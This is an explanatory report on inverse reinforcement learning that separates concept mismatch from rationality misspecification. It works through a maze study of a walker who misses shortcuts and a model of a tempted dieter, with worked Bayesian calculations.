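# Concept mismatch and rationality misspecification: two errors in inferring values from behaviour

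## Inferring values from behaviour

Inferring someone's values from her behaviour means working out what she wants by watching what she does. Economists do this when they estimate consumers' preferences from their purchases. Computer scientists do it when they want a machine to learn its goals from people, because nobody can write those goals down precisely enough. The inference can be difficult even for small choices. Suppose a woman takes a pill that doctors agree does nothing for her complaint. She may enjoy a side effect, such as drowsiness, she may wrongly believe that the drug works, or she may have picked up the wrong packet. Steinhardt and Evans use this example in an essay on the pitfalls of such inference to show that a single action can support quite different conclusions about a person's preferences.

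A woman might swallow a pill because she enjoys the drowsiness, because she believes the drug works, or because she picked up the wrong packet. The first explanation concerns her values, the second her view of the situation, and the third a failure to do what she intended. An observer who knows only that she swallowed the pill has to assume something about how she sees the situation and how she chooses before he can infer what she wants. Concept mismatch is the error of getting her view of the situation wrong, and rationality misspecification is the error of getting her way of choosing wrong.

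### Reward, policy, dynamics

The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour supplies the evidence. The learner is the computer program or human analyst that draws conclusions from it. A reward function assigns numbers to situations or actions to represent how much the demonstrator values them. A policy is the rule by which she picks an action in each situation, and it may involve chance. The dynamics are the way actions change the situation. For example, turning a car's key usually starts the engine. Her beliefs about the dynamics can be wrong.

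Most choices also have consequences that arrive later, and people tend to count later rewards for less. Discounting puts a number on this. With a discount factor of 0.9 a day, a reward of 10 that is two days off counts as 8.1 today. The worth of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is the current situation, a the action, R the reward function and γ the discount factor. T gives the probability of each next situation s′, and V(s′) is the reward the demonstrator can expect from s′ onward.

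Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the computer-science version to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell and show that econometricians had been working on nearly the same mathematics since the 1980s. As an example of IRL at scale, they cite Google Maps, where engineers fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Routes recommended using the model scored 16 to 24% better on a global measure of quality.

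A learner could copy behaviour without inferring a reward function, which works while conditions stay the same. The advantage of IRL is that an inferred reward can also predict behaviour in new situations. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learner that infers a dislike of spinach from meals at home and can then predict an order in a restaurant. How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on its use. A reward function used only to improve imitation need not match what the demonstrator wants, but one meant to identify what she wants has failed if it predicts her behaviour for the wrong reasons. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) draws this distinction at the outset.

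### Values, a picture and a way of deciding

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a decision-maker by five quantities: a utility function, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, and three settings for how she chooses. Those settings fix whether her plans are consistent over time, how steeply she discounts and how noisy her choices are. Grouping the three settings together leaves a scheme with three parts. Behaviour results from values, a picture of the situation and a way of deciding. In symbols,

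π = D(R, M)

where π is the policy, R the reward function, M the demonstrator's picture and D her way of deciding. M covers the features she distinguishes, the options she thinks she has and the dynamics she believes in. It need not be detailed. Rane and colleagues use the word construal for the simplified picture with which a person plans, since keeping every detail in mind takes effort.

A standard learner fixes its own version of the picture, M̂, and its own version of the decision process, D̂, which researchers call a decision model or planner. It then considers a set of candidate reward functions, called the hypothesis space. For each candidate R, it predicts how a person with that reward would behave under M̂ and D̂, and it favours the candidates whose predictions fit the record. The learner never revises M̂ or D̂, so if either is wrong, it can compensate only by changing the reward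 function it infers.

Some learners infer more than one unknown at once. Evans and colleagues infer preferences, beliefs and biases together, and Rane and colleagues infer the construal along with the reward. Many more combinations of these unknowns will then fit the same record, often too many to tell apart from behaviour alone.

### Boltzmann rationality

A learner that assumes flawless choice gives every slip a probability of zero, so a single slip can eliminate the true reward function. Most work therefore uses a more forgiving decision model, Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely but mistakes happen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, for a simple choice among known options, in this form:

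P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If two options are worth 2 and 1 and β = 1, she picks the better one with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is about 73%. With β = 0.1, the probability is 1.221 / 2.326, or about 52%, which is close to chance.

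The learner inverts the formula with Bayes' rule to infer values from choices. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses, that option A is worth 2 and option B is worth 1, or the reverse, and starts by treating them as equally likely. Each choice of A by the demonstrator multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e^β. The table shows the learner's beliefs after five choices of A in a row.

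| β | Chance that she picks the better option | Learner's confidence that A is better after five choices of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | practically 100% |

The same five choices are nearly worthless or nearly conclusive as evidence, depending on the β the learner assumes. If the true β is 0.1, there is about a 45% chance that the demonstrator will pick the worse option in most of her five choices. When she does, a learner that assumes β = 1 backs the wrong hypothesis with at least 73% confidence. Simulations and mathematical analysis in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also indicate that setting β too high is especially harmful.

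The learner also cannot determine β from the choices alone. Options worth 20 and 10 with β = 0.1 produce the same behaviour as options worth 2 and 1 with β = 1, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the learner already knows the rewards.

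Researchers agree less about what the randomness represents than about the formula. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a demonstrator whose reward is, on average, within some margin of the best possible, where a wider margin means a lower β. Econometricians derive the same expression from a person who makes no mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, she always takes the best option, but some of what makes it best is visible only to her. If the hidden parts follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, her choices look to the analyst exactly like Boltzmann choices. A figure of 73% may therefore measure her carelessness or how much the analyst cannot see.

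*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model of human choice and notes that β is normally one fixed number. For reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train an AI system on people's comparisons of its answers, the paper proposes letting β vary with how reliable each comparison is likely to be. Researchers disagree about how much human irrationality one coefficient can capture. The 2022 work on rationality levels found that a fitted β could approximate many known systematic biases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues instead that noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of their own goals, and that sound inference needs richer models of limited reasoning.

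Notation differs between papers. Evans and colleagues write α for the rationality coefficient. Rawat and Rust use β for the discount factor, while Rane and colleagues use it for a weight on randomness, so in their paper a larger β means a less predictable person.

### The two errors

Rationality misspecification occurs when the learner's model of how the demonstrator makes decisions, D̂, differs from how the demonstrator actually makes them, D. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. She accurately understands the deadline and how tedious the work is. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting saves no effort and slightly lowers the reward. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes rational choice plus noise therefore infers with high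 confidence that Alice does not care about the task. When she finishes on the ninth day, it treats the whole sequence as noise and returns to roughly its initial estimate. A learner that allows for Alice giving too much weight to the present never becomes confident that she does not care.

Rationality misspecification can occur even when the demonstrator is rational. If a learner assumes that a careful person is careless, its decision model is wrong, and it will learn too little from her behaviour.

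Concept mismatch occurs when the learner describes the situation, its features or its workings differently from the demonstrator, so M̂ is not M. It has two forms with different symptoms.

In one error, the learner assumes that the demonstrator knows something she does not. Rane and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who stands in the bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. If she has not noticed the lane, her behaviour is ordinary, but a learner that assumes she knows what the lane is for may conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. Steinhardt and Evans describe a milder case, in which a person walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed infers that she wanted a walk. The mistaken assumption can also be about her options. If the learner thinks she could have done something that was beyond her, it may infer that she strongly prefers not to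 do it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own method, because demonstrations don't come with a list of options and the learner has to guess them.

In the other form, the learner lacks something. A driver takes the longer road because she likes the view, but the learner's map records only distance and traffic. Every reward function in its hypothesis space is a trade-off between those two, so observing more trips will not lead it to the right answer. The learner can also lack an observation. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers medical records, which may leave out things the clinician could see when she made her decision, so that a sound treatment looks like a poor one. The paper's method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions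 look optimal.

A learner that overestimates what the demonstrator knows tends to infer preferences she doesn't have, such as a wish for a collision. If the learner instead lacks one of her concepts, it tends to interpret some of her correct actions as mistakes. The second error is usually harder to correct, because the learner has to find a concept it never had rather than remove something from its model of her knowledge.

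### One problem or two

Much of the technical literature treats both errors as a single problem. An IRL algorithm works by inverting a behavioural model, a rule that leads from reward function to policy. In the notation above, this rule contains both D and M. A mistake in either makes the rule wrong, and the algorithm does not distinguish between the two. Rane and colleagues, who did most to define concept mismatch, present it as a form of misspecified inverse planning. Steinhardt and Evans classify wrong assumptions about a person's options, her information and her long-term plans all as model misspecification.

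Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, go furthest in treating false beliefs and irrational choices alike. They start from the Bellman equation, the recursive formula for the value of acting optimally, and change one term at a time. Replacing the best action with a Boltzmann choice models a noisy person, and shrinking the discount factor models a short-sighted one. Raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling models a person with an illusion of control, who for large n treats the most likely outcome as certain. This last change is a false belief about the dynamics, but they list it with noise and impatience because one inference procedure handles them all. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, don't need to separate the two errors either. They ask how far the demonstrator's policy can depart from the one the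 learner's model predicts before the inferred reward goes wrong, and the cause of the departure doesn't affect the answer. On this view, the sensible response to either error is a better behavioural model.

The case for two problems rests on what happens outside the formula. Return to the woman with the pill, and tell her that trials found no benefit. If she took it out of a false belief, she will probably stop. If she picked up the wrong packet, the information is no help, and a tidier cupboard might be. Asking her questions separates the explanations too, since she can report what she believes about the drug but cannot report a slip that she never noticed. The harm may differ as well: a false belief pushes every inference in the same direction, while an occasional slip mostly adds uncertainty. (Alice's delays show that this last contrast is imperfect, because a steady bias in choosing also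 pushes in one direction.)

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver's limited attention with parameters separate from her reward, and report that standard IRL is not guaranteed to recover behaviour of this kind. Evans and colleagues showed 71 people a simulated walk to a place to eat and asked them to explain the route in their own words. Most of the answers appealed to a preference, a false belief or a temptation. This shows that people naturally distinguish what someone wants from the errors in how they pursue it, but not that a learner needs to make this distinction.

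Someone who thinks there is one problem can accept all of this and reply that telling, asking and tidying are ways of estimating different parameters of one large model. Cases of forgetting give this reply some support. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting her passwords, from which a learner might infer that she likes resetting them. *More Than Irrational* (2025) offers a general model of apparently irrational behaviour as the product of imperfect memory. A forgetful person may choose sensibly given what she still remembers, so whether her error lies in her picture of the world or in her decision-making depends on which of the two includes memory. The woman with the wrong packet is a similarly unclear case, since she had a false belief about what the packet held. Those who see two problems can grant that such cases are unclear and still point to Alice, who misreads nothing,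 and to the pedestrian in the bike lane, who chooses reasonably given what she has noticed.

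## Mistaken concepts alone: a walker who misses a shortcut

Rane and colleagues wanted a case like the pedestrian in the bike lane, but one in which they could check a learner's conclusion against the truth, so they wrote a story about coffee and turned it into a maze. In the story, a woman can buy coffee at a family bakery that also sells her favourite pastry, or at a fast-food place with a queue and decent but overpriced coffee. She strongly prefers the bakery and will walk any distance to it as long as she believes she can get there. The bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings, some of which have unlocked doors that anyone could cut through. She does not know this, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows about the doors will conclude that she prefers fast food.

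The walker picks the place she likes best among those she thinks she can reach, and the observer correctly assumes that she decides this way. They disagree only about where she can walk. In the notation introduced earlier, D̂ equals D but M̂ does not equal M, so any error in the inference comes from concept mismatch.

### The maze

Each maze is a grid with a starting square, a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blue blocks. Dark blue squares stop a walker, but the light blue squares inside the blocks, which Rane and colleagues call notches, let her through. The design follows *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023), which argues that people get stuck in one way of seeing a problem because it takes effort to represent details and to switch representations. A walker who has taken the blocks for solid walls is therefore likely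 to do so again in the next maze, and her detours will not average out over many walks as random slips would.

The formal idea of a construal comes from *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021). A task contains many cause-and-effect relationships, for example that stepping towards a certain square puts you on it. A construal is the subset that a person plans with. If a walker leaves out the relationship that makes a notch passable, she plans with different dynamics but the same squares, available moves and rewards.

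### Two ways to read a walk

Let ζ stand for the record of a walk, meaning every square the walker stood on and the step she took from it. A standard learner applies Bayes' rule to the reward function R alone:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ), where P(ζ | R) = Π π(a | s; R, T)

P(R) is the probability the learner gave R before seeing the walk. The term π(a | s; R, T) is the probability that a noisy but competent planner with reward R, in a maze that works according to T, takes step a from square s. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the probability of the whole walk. This learner, called the reward-only learner, uses the true dynamics for T, so it assumes the walker has full knowledge of the notches.

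The joint learner treats her picture of the maze as a second unknown. Let T̃ stand for the construed dynamics, the way she believes the maze works:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ), where P(ζ | R, T̃) = Π π(a | s; R, T̃)

The formula for the walk changes only by replacing T with T̃, so the planner and its amount of noise stay the same. To find the probability of a given reward, the joint learner adds up the joint probabilities of that reward with each possible construal.

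Rane and colleagues tried both learners on simulated walkers in 2023. They combined two preferences, for pink or for yellow, with two construals, with or without the notches, to make four scenarios. Each learner saw a walker go through three mazes. When the walker knew about the notches, the two learners did about equally well. The learners' results differed for the walker who prefers pink and overlooks the notches. In one maze she reached the pink goal by going round the blocks. In the other two, only a notch led to it, so she settled for yellow. The reward-only learner confidently inferred that she prefers yellow. The joint learner inferred that she prefers pink, although she had reached it in only one of the three mazes.

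### Why extra noise does not help

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the confidence comes from. Suppose a learner records only which goal the walker reaches, and the walker picks her preferred goal with probability p whenever she thinks she can reach both. She visits pink once and yellow twice. The reward-only learner believes that both goals were within her reach every time, so it gives this record probability p(1 − p)² if she prefers pink and (1 − p)p² if she prefers yellow. With p = 0.9, the odds are nine to one for yellow.

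The joint learner also considers that she may have thought the pink goal out of reach in the last two mazes. If she prefers pink and overlooks notches, her two visits to yellow were certain, and the record has probability 0.9. If she prefers yellow and overlooks notches, the record has probability 0.1. If she knows about the notches, the probability is 0.009 if she prefers pink and 0.081 if she prefers yellow. Starting from equal odds on the four combinations, the probability that she prefers pink is 0.909/1.090, or 83%.

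| Chance p that she picks the goal she prefers | Reward-only learner's confidence in yellow (wrong) | Joint learner's confidence in pink (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |

Here p plays the role of the rationality coefficient. Someone who mistook the problem for rationality misspecification would probably try to fix it by assuming a more careless walker, which means moving up the table. This makes the reward-only learner less confident in the wrong answer, but at best it ends up favouring neither answer.

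More data of the same kind make the reward-only learner more confident in the wrong colour. With five closed-courtyard mazes and one open maze, its odds for yellow rise to 6,561 to one, while the joint learner stays at about 85% for pink. The joint learner's success in the simulation depends on the open maze, the only one where the walker could reach the pink goal without a notch. Without that maze, a walker who overlooks notches behaves exactly the same whether she prefers pink or yellow. With only two closed mazes, the joint learner leans towards yellow at 64%. That is still far better than the reward-only learner's 99%, because an unsure learner can look for more evidence.

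The joint learner also depends on the experimenters' prior knowledge. They knew that a walker might overlook notches, and they built that possibility into the learner. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this, adding that real settings have countless more features and that their simple hard-coded construal model would clearly not be enough for them. The simulation is an existence proof that concept mismatch alone can reverse an inferred preference, and that a learner can avoid the mistake if somebody has already guessed what the person might not know.

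### What a hundred people concluded

Rane and colleagues then showed each of 100 human participants replays of all the same walks. Participants answered true-or-false questions about whether the walker realised that she could pass through notches and whether she preferred pink to yellow. The table compares their answers about preference with the two learners' conclusions.

| Walker | Participants who judged her preference correctly | Reward-only learner | Joint learner |
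|---|---|---|---|
| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 99% | right | right |
| Overlooks notches, prefers pink | 70% | wrong | right |
| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 98% | right | right |
| Overlooks notches, prefers yellow | 98% | right | right |

Seventy correct answers out of a hundred is well above chance. Most people did not simply count visits, since that would have led them to yellow.

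The paper's summary figures are the correlations between people's answers and the learners' answers, 0.970 for the joint learner and 0.757 for the reward-only learner. Each is calculated from four scenarios, which are too few for a correlation to mean much. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, four pairs of observations are equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1. A correlation at least as far from zero as 0.757 would then occur by chance about a quarter of the time, which matches the paper's p-value of 0.242.

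The two correlations also add almost nothing to the percentages, as a calculation not included in the paper shows. Rane and colleagues scored "true" as 1 and "false" as −1, so the participants' average scores for "she prefers pink" are, in the table's order, 0.98, 0.40, −0.96 and −0.96. A learner that was right and completely sure in every scenario would score 1, 1, −1 and −1, which has a correlation of 0.970 with the participants' scores. A learner that was equally sure but wrong only about the walker who prefers pink and overlooks notches would score 1, −1, −1 and −1, which has a correlation of 0.757. So the whole difference between the published correlations comes from that one walker.

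The instructions limit the conclusions further. Before they began, participants read that each person always goes to her preferred goal if she thinks it is accessible, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who is not paying attention to notches. The instructions thus supplied both the decision model and the alternative construal. The result is good evidence that, under those conditions, people can work out both a preference and an oversight from a few walks. It cannot show that people distinguish concept mismatch from rationality misspecification, because none of the walkers was careless, impatient or tempted. The open-ended explanations that Evans and colleagues collected come closer to a test, since their participants had to think of false beliefs and temptations for themselves.

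### A bound that allows too much

Rane and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect trouble. They take it from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who asked how much a learner loses when the expert it watches acts under different dynamics, such as a driver whose car handles differently. Their theorem puts a ceiling on the loss:

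loss ≤ γ × Rmax ÷ (1 − γ)² × d

Here γ is the discount factor, Rmax is the largest absolute reward, and d measures the mismatch. For each situation and action, we add up the absolute differences between the true and believed probabilities of each possible next situation, and d is the largest of these totals. A walker who steps towards a notch moves onto it with probability 1, but if she takes it for a wall, she believes that she will stay where she is with probability 1. The two differences add up to 2, which is the highest value d can take.

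With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the ceiling is 0.9 ÷ 0.01 × 2 = 180. But rewards between −1 and 1 per step give a discounted total of at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and at least −10. No two ways of behaving can therefore differ by more than 20, so a ceiling of 180 excludes nothing. For a passage that the walker wrongly believes shut, the formula excludes something only when γ is below 0.5, which would mean that a reward two steps away counts for less than a quarter of its face value. With γ at 0.9, it is informative only if d is below about 0.22, so that no belief about a step misplaces more than 11 percentage points of probability. The formula might therefore suit a driver who slightly misjudges her brakes, but not someone who mistakes a door for a wall.

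Both papers call the bound tight. Viano and colleagues support this with an example that has a starting point, a good end state and a bad one, in which the loss equals γ ÷ (1 − γ) × d. At the same settings the loss is 18, the entire range of outcomes in the example. The example establishes that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but 18 is a tenth of what the bound allows.

The theorem also gives no direct support to Rane and colleagues' conclusion that a learner may drastically misjudge what the walker wants. Viano and colleagues compare two policies by the reward each collects on the learner's own task. They do not compare the reward functions the learner inferred. And an upper bound on a loss cannot show that any loss occurs. The conclusion therefore rests on the twelve simulated walks, which do show a wrong inference.

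Viano and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't require guessing the expert's beliefs. Their learner trains against an imaginary opponent, who takes over with probability 1 − α and makes the most damaging move available. In grid mazes with mild mismatches (d below 0.4), this learner stayed close to the ideal while standard IRL declined, though it sometimes did slightly worse than standard IRL when the mismatch was small. To cover a mismatch of size d, the designer has to set α at 1 − d/2. For the overlooked door, d is 2 and α is 0, so the opponent makes every move and the learner can't learn anything. General caution is a reasonable defence against small errors of belief, but it doesn't help when a belief is completely wrong about one step, because the learner then has to find out which step it is.

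### Whether concepts come first

Rane and colleagues (2023) call concept alignment a prerequisite for value alignment, meaning that a machine has to represent a situation as the person does before it can get her values right. Besides the maze, they mention someone who does not apply for financial support because she has never heard that she qualifies, and a teenager who vapes without knowing the health risks. A machine should not read either person's behaviour as a considered preference.

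Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) make the general case in *Concept Alignment*. In one of their examples, a young child thinks that a tall thin glass holds more juice than a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. An adult and this child will find it hard to agree on a fair share of juice because the child has no concept of volume, so their apparent disagreement about fairness is partly about quantity. Another example is a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk, which they attribute to the system having no concept of someone crossing there. They argue that human feedback on an AI system's behaviour does not reveal whether the system has formed human-like concepts.

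The maze experiment supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. When the walker prefers yellow and overlooks the notches, the reward-only learner is wrong about what she knows but still infers her preference correctly. So even in this experiment, concept alignment is not strictly necessary for a correct inference. The paper concludes, more cautiously than its title, that value alignment "may often be impossible" without concept alignment.

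The joint learner estimates the walker's concepts and values together from the same walks, and each estimate helps with the other. In the simplified calculation above, with p at 0.9, it gives a 92% probability that the walker overlooks notches. If it is also given her preference for pink at the start, that probability rises to 99%.

Rane and colleagues write that concepts affect what a person values and even what she is capable of valuing, but their experiment does not test this larger part of the claim. In the model of construals they use, the rewards are the same under every construal, so a walker who overlooks a notch wants the bakery as much as one who sees it, and only misses a route. She also has the concept of a door, whereas the child lacks the concept of volume. The experiment is about a false belief about how to reach a goal, and it leaves open what a learner should do when a person's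 goals depend on concepts the learner does not share.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (May 2026) makes a weaker version of the ordering claim. It puts shared representations first as a matter of operational order, not philosophical superiority, and accepts that RLHF and similar methods work where people and the system already happen to share a representation. The claim that concepts should be checked first where there is reason to doubt them is easier to defend. There is such a reason in the two mazes with the closed courtyard, but not in the open maze.

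### The paper's own diagnosis

Rane and colleagues class the walker's case as misspecified inverse planning, which is enough to support the one-problem reading. They even blame the failure on the assumption that people plan optimally, which they reject, citing the psychology of limited reasoning. They write that the standard learner in the maze goes wrong at the level of concepts "because it assumes an optimal policy".

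This conflates the planner's optimality with the accuracy of its map, which their own formulas treat separately. The joint learner also assumes a planner that is optimal apart from noise, but it lets the planner start from a false map. Rawat and Rust state the usual assumption more exactly in their 2026 survey: people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the effects of their actions. The woman who walks to the fast-food place fits that assumption. The false assumption was that the learner already knew her beliefs.

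The walks alone can't show that the woman's map is mistaken. The true map would produce the same walks if her planner never stepped on light blue squares, or if her planner were ordinary and her reward function penalised cutting through other people's buildings. So if the learner has only the walks, the objection that there is only one problem, and that the line between map and planner is a matter of convention, is sound. As with the pill, information can separate the explanations, because only a woman who had overlooked the doors will change her route once somebody mentions them.

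Researchers have developed the idea in several ways since 2024. Three of the four people behind the maze study also contributed to Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, which covers the broader question of how similarly people and machines represent the world. Banerjee and colleagues kept the model of construals and estimated a person's tendency to ignore certain kinds of object, so the learner no longer has to choose between two ready-made pictures. Their approach depends on that model being right, but *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) reports that a rival model better predicts which objects people inspect while they plan.

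*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers a person who shows a robot how to do a task while attending to some features of it and neglecting others. Rane and colleagues would put this neglect into the person's construal. The paper's method instead puts it into the decision model, by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient. The robot then asks for new demonstrations and directs the person's attention to the features that the earlier ones left unclear. In the new data, those features get a high coefficient and the rest a low one, while the reward function stays the same for both sets of demonstrations.

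A robot that can ask may need no further modelling, since a low coefficient stops it from inferring a preference about something the person was not thinking about. In the courtyard example, a low coefficient for notches would indicate that the woman's route is poor evidence of her preferences about them. But it would not represent her mistaken belief that an unlocked door was a wall, which a learner must account for to predict that she will change her route when a friend shows her the door.

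## Mistaken decision model alone: a dieter at the doughnut shop

The woman who overlooks the doors has a false map but chooses in an ordinary way. Evans and colleagues had already worked out the opposite case in 2015. Their setting is a grid neighbourhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of the same doughnut store. A walker sets out along the shortest road to the café, but just before she gets there, she turns into one of the doughnut stores and eats.

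Her route is odd whatever she likes best. She should have kept walking if she wanted the café, and the other branch was slightly closer to her starting point if she wanted a doughnut. Evans and colleagues explore temptation as an explanation. She prefers the café and means to eat there, but gives in when the doughnuts are close. This explanation doesn't depend on her lacking information, since she knows the roads, the shops and their opening hours as well as any observer. In this report's notation, M̂ equals M but D̂ does not equal D.

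### How a preference reverses

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists use to describe people who make plans and then abandon them:

discounted worth = value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

The constant k sets how steeply a person discounts. In this example, k = 1, the doughnut is worth 5, and the café meal, which comes two steps later, is worth 10.

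| Steps to the doughnut shop | Doughnut | Café meal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 3.33 |

The dieter prefers the café when she is four steps away, but prefers the doughnut once she reaches the shop door. Neither meal has changed, and she has learned nothing on the way.

Ordinary discounting, with a fixed factor for each step, cannot produce this. With a factor of 0.9, the café meal is worth 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 times as much as the doughnut from any distance, so a person who sets out for the café carries on past the shop. In a talk on the paper, Evans said that any discounting other than the fixed-factor kind makes a person's plans inconsistent over time. In the paper's example, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, she wants the $100.

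What the dieter does depends on whether she foresees the reversal, as well as on her discount curve. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive walker from a sophisticated one. The naive walker predicts her later choices using the discounts that apply from where she stands now, so at the start she expects to walk past the doughnuts. The sophisticated walker knows that her discounts will have changed by the time she reaches the shop door, and that she will eat a doughnut. She therefore values the short road at 1.00, the doughnut's value from the start, instead of 1.43, the value of the café meal. A road that avoids the shop is two steps longer and reaches the café in eight steps, which makes the meal worth 10 ÷ 9, or 1.11. She takes the longer road, although the shorter one would save her time if she could trust herself to pass the shop.

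### What a learner without temptation concludes

Suppose a learner assumes that people choose noisily but steadily, with no temptation. A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what this learner would infer about the dieter's values. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the café is worth 2 to the dieter and a doughnut 1, or the reverse. It sets β at 1 and ignores the effort of walking.

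If there is only one doughnut shop, each walk shows only that she chose the doughnut at the door. A doughnut lover does this 73% of the time and a café lover 27%, so each walk multiplies the odds that she prefers doughnuts by 2.72.

Passing up the nearer branch is evidence against a love of doughnuts. A doughnut lover who anticipates her own noisy choice at the second shop values setting off towards the café at 1.73, against 2 for a doughnut from the nearer branch, so she passes up that branch 43% of the time. A café lover compares the same 1.73 with 1 and passes it up 68% of the time. The probability of passing up the nearer branch and then buying a doughnut at the second shop is 0.43 × 0.73 = 0.32 for the doughnut lover and 0.68 × 0.27 = 0.18 for the café lover. Each such walk therefore still multiplies the odds for doughnuts by about 1.74.

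A second learner also considers a third hypothesis, a naive café lover for whom the two values swap at the door. This learner initially assigns probability 1/2 to the doughnut lover and 1/4 to each kind of café lover.

| Identical walks observed | Steady learner, one doughnut shop: confidence in doughnuts (wrong) | Steady learner, nearer branch passed up: confidence in doughnuts (wrong) | Learner that allows for temptation, nearer branch passed up: confidence in the café (right) |
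|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% | 82% |
| 10 | practically 100% | 99.6% | 98% |

The two learners see the same ten walks and reach opposite conclusions with near certainty. The steady learner treats each visit to the doughnut shop as an independent slip, and ten independent slips in the same direction would be very unlikely. But her slips are not independent, because temptation pulls her the same way every time she passes the door. More data of this kind therefore make the learner's error worse.

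The extra hypothesis helps only if the record includes behaviour that temptation predicts but taste does not. Without the nearer branch, a doughnut lover and a tempted café lover behave identically. The second learner then settles at 67% for doughnuts, the two-to-one weighting it started with, however many more walks it observes.

### Inferring temptation, beliefs and taste together

The learner that Evans and colleagues built considers far more possibilities because it jointly infers all five quantities that describe a walker. It starts by treating all values within a bounded range of each quantity as equally likely. Each restaurant has one reward on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is tempting at short range. The learner calculates how probable the observed steps are under every combination of values on a grid, then applies Bayes' rule.

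Taking the walker's knowledge for granted, it concludes that a walk ending in doughnuts means she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not much more, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop. With the numbers above, a doughnut worth 5 and k = 1, she would not have set out for a café meal worth less than 7, and she would have walked past the shop for one worth more than 15.

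Evans and colleagues also gave the learner three walks by the same person, two ending at a doughnut store and one at the café by the longer road. The learner inferred a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and this probability rose when they lowered the initial probability of very noisy behaviour. A version that did not model temptation inferred that she prefers doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise, so it could predict little about her next choice.

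### Three readings of one route

So far both learners have known that the walker's beliefs are correct. Without that assumption, at least three accounts fit a walk that ends at the doughnut shop. She may like doughnuts best. She may prefer the café but give in to temptation. Or she may prefer the café but wrongly believe that it has closed for the day, which would make a doughnut the sensible second choice. The last account is a concept mismatch, like the courtyard example, and a single walk along one road can't rule it out.

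Other observations can tell the kinds of walker apart. The table shows what each kind does after one change to the neighbourhood, with the same values as before. The first column adds a lit sign in the café window that she can see from the start, the second adds a road that avoids the doughnut shop and is two steps longer, and the third adds an identical doughnut shop off the road and one step closer to her.

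| Account | Café visibly open | Longer road available | Nearer doughnut shop available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste: she likes doughnuts best | eats a doughnut | takes the short road | uses the nearer shop |
| Temptation that she does not foresee | eats a doughnut | takes the short road | passes it up, stops at the second |
| Temptation that she foresees | eats a doughnut | takes the longer road to the café | uses the nearer shop |
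| Ignorance: she thinks the café has closed | eats at the café | takes the short road | uses the nearer shop |

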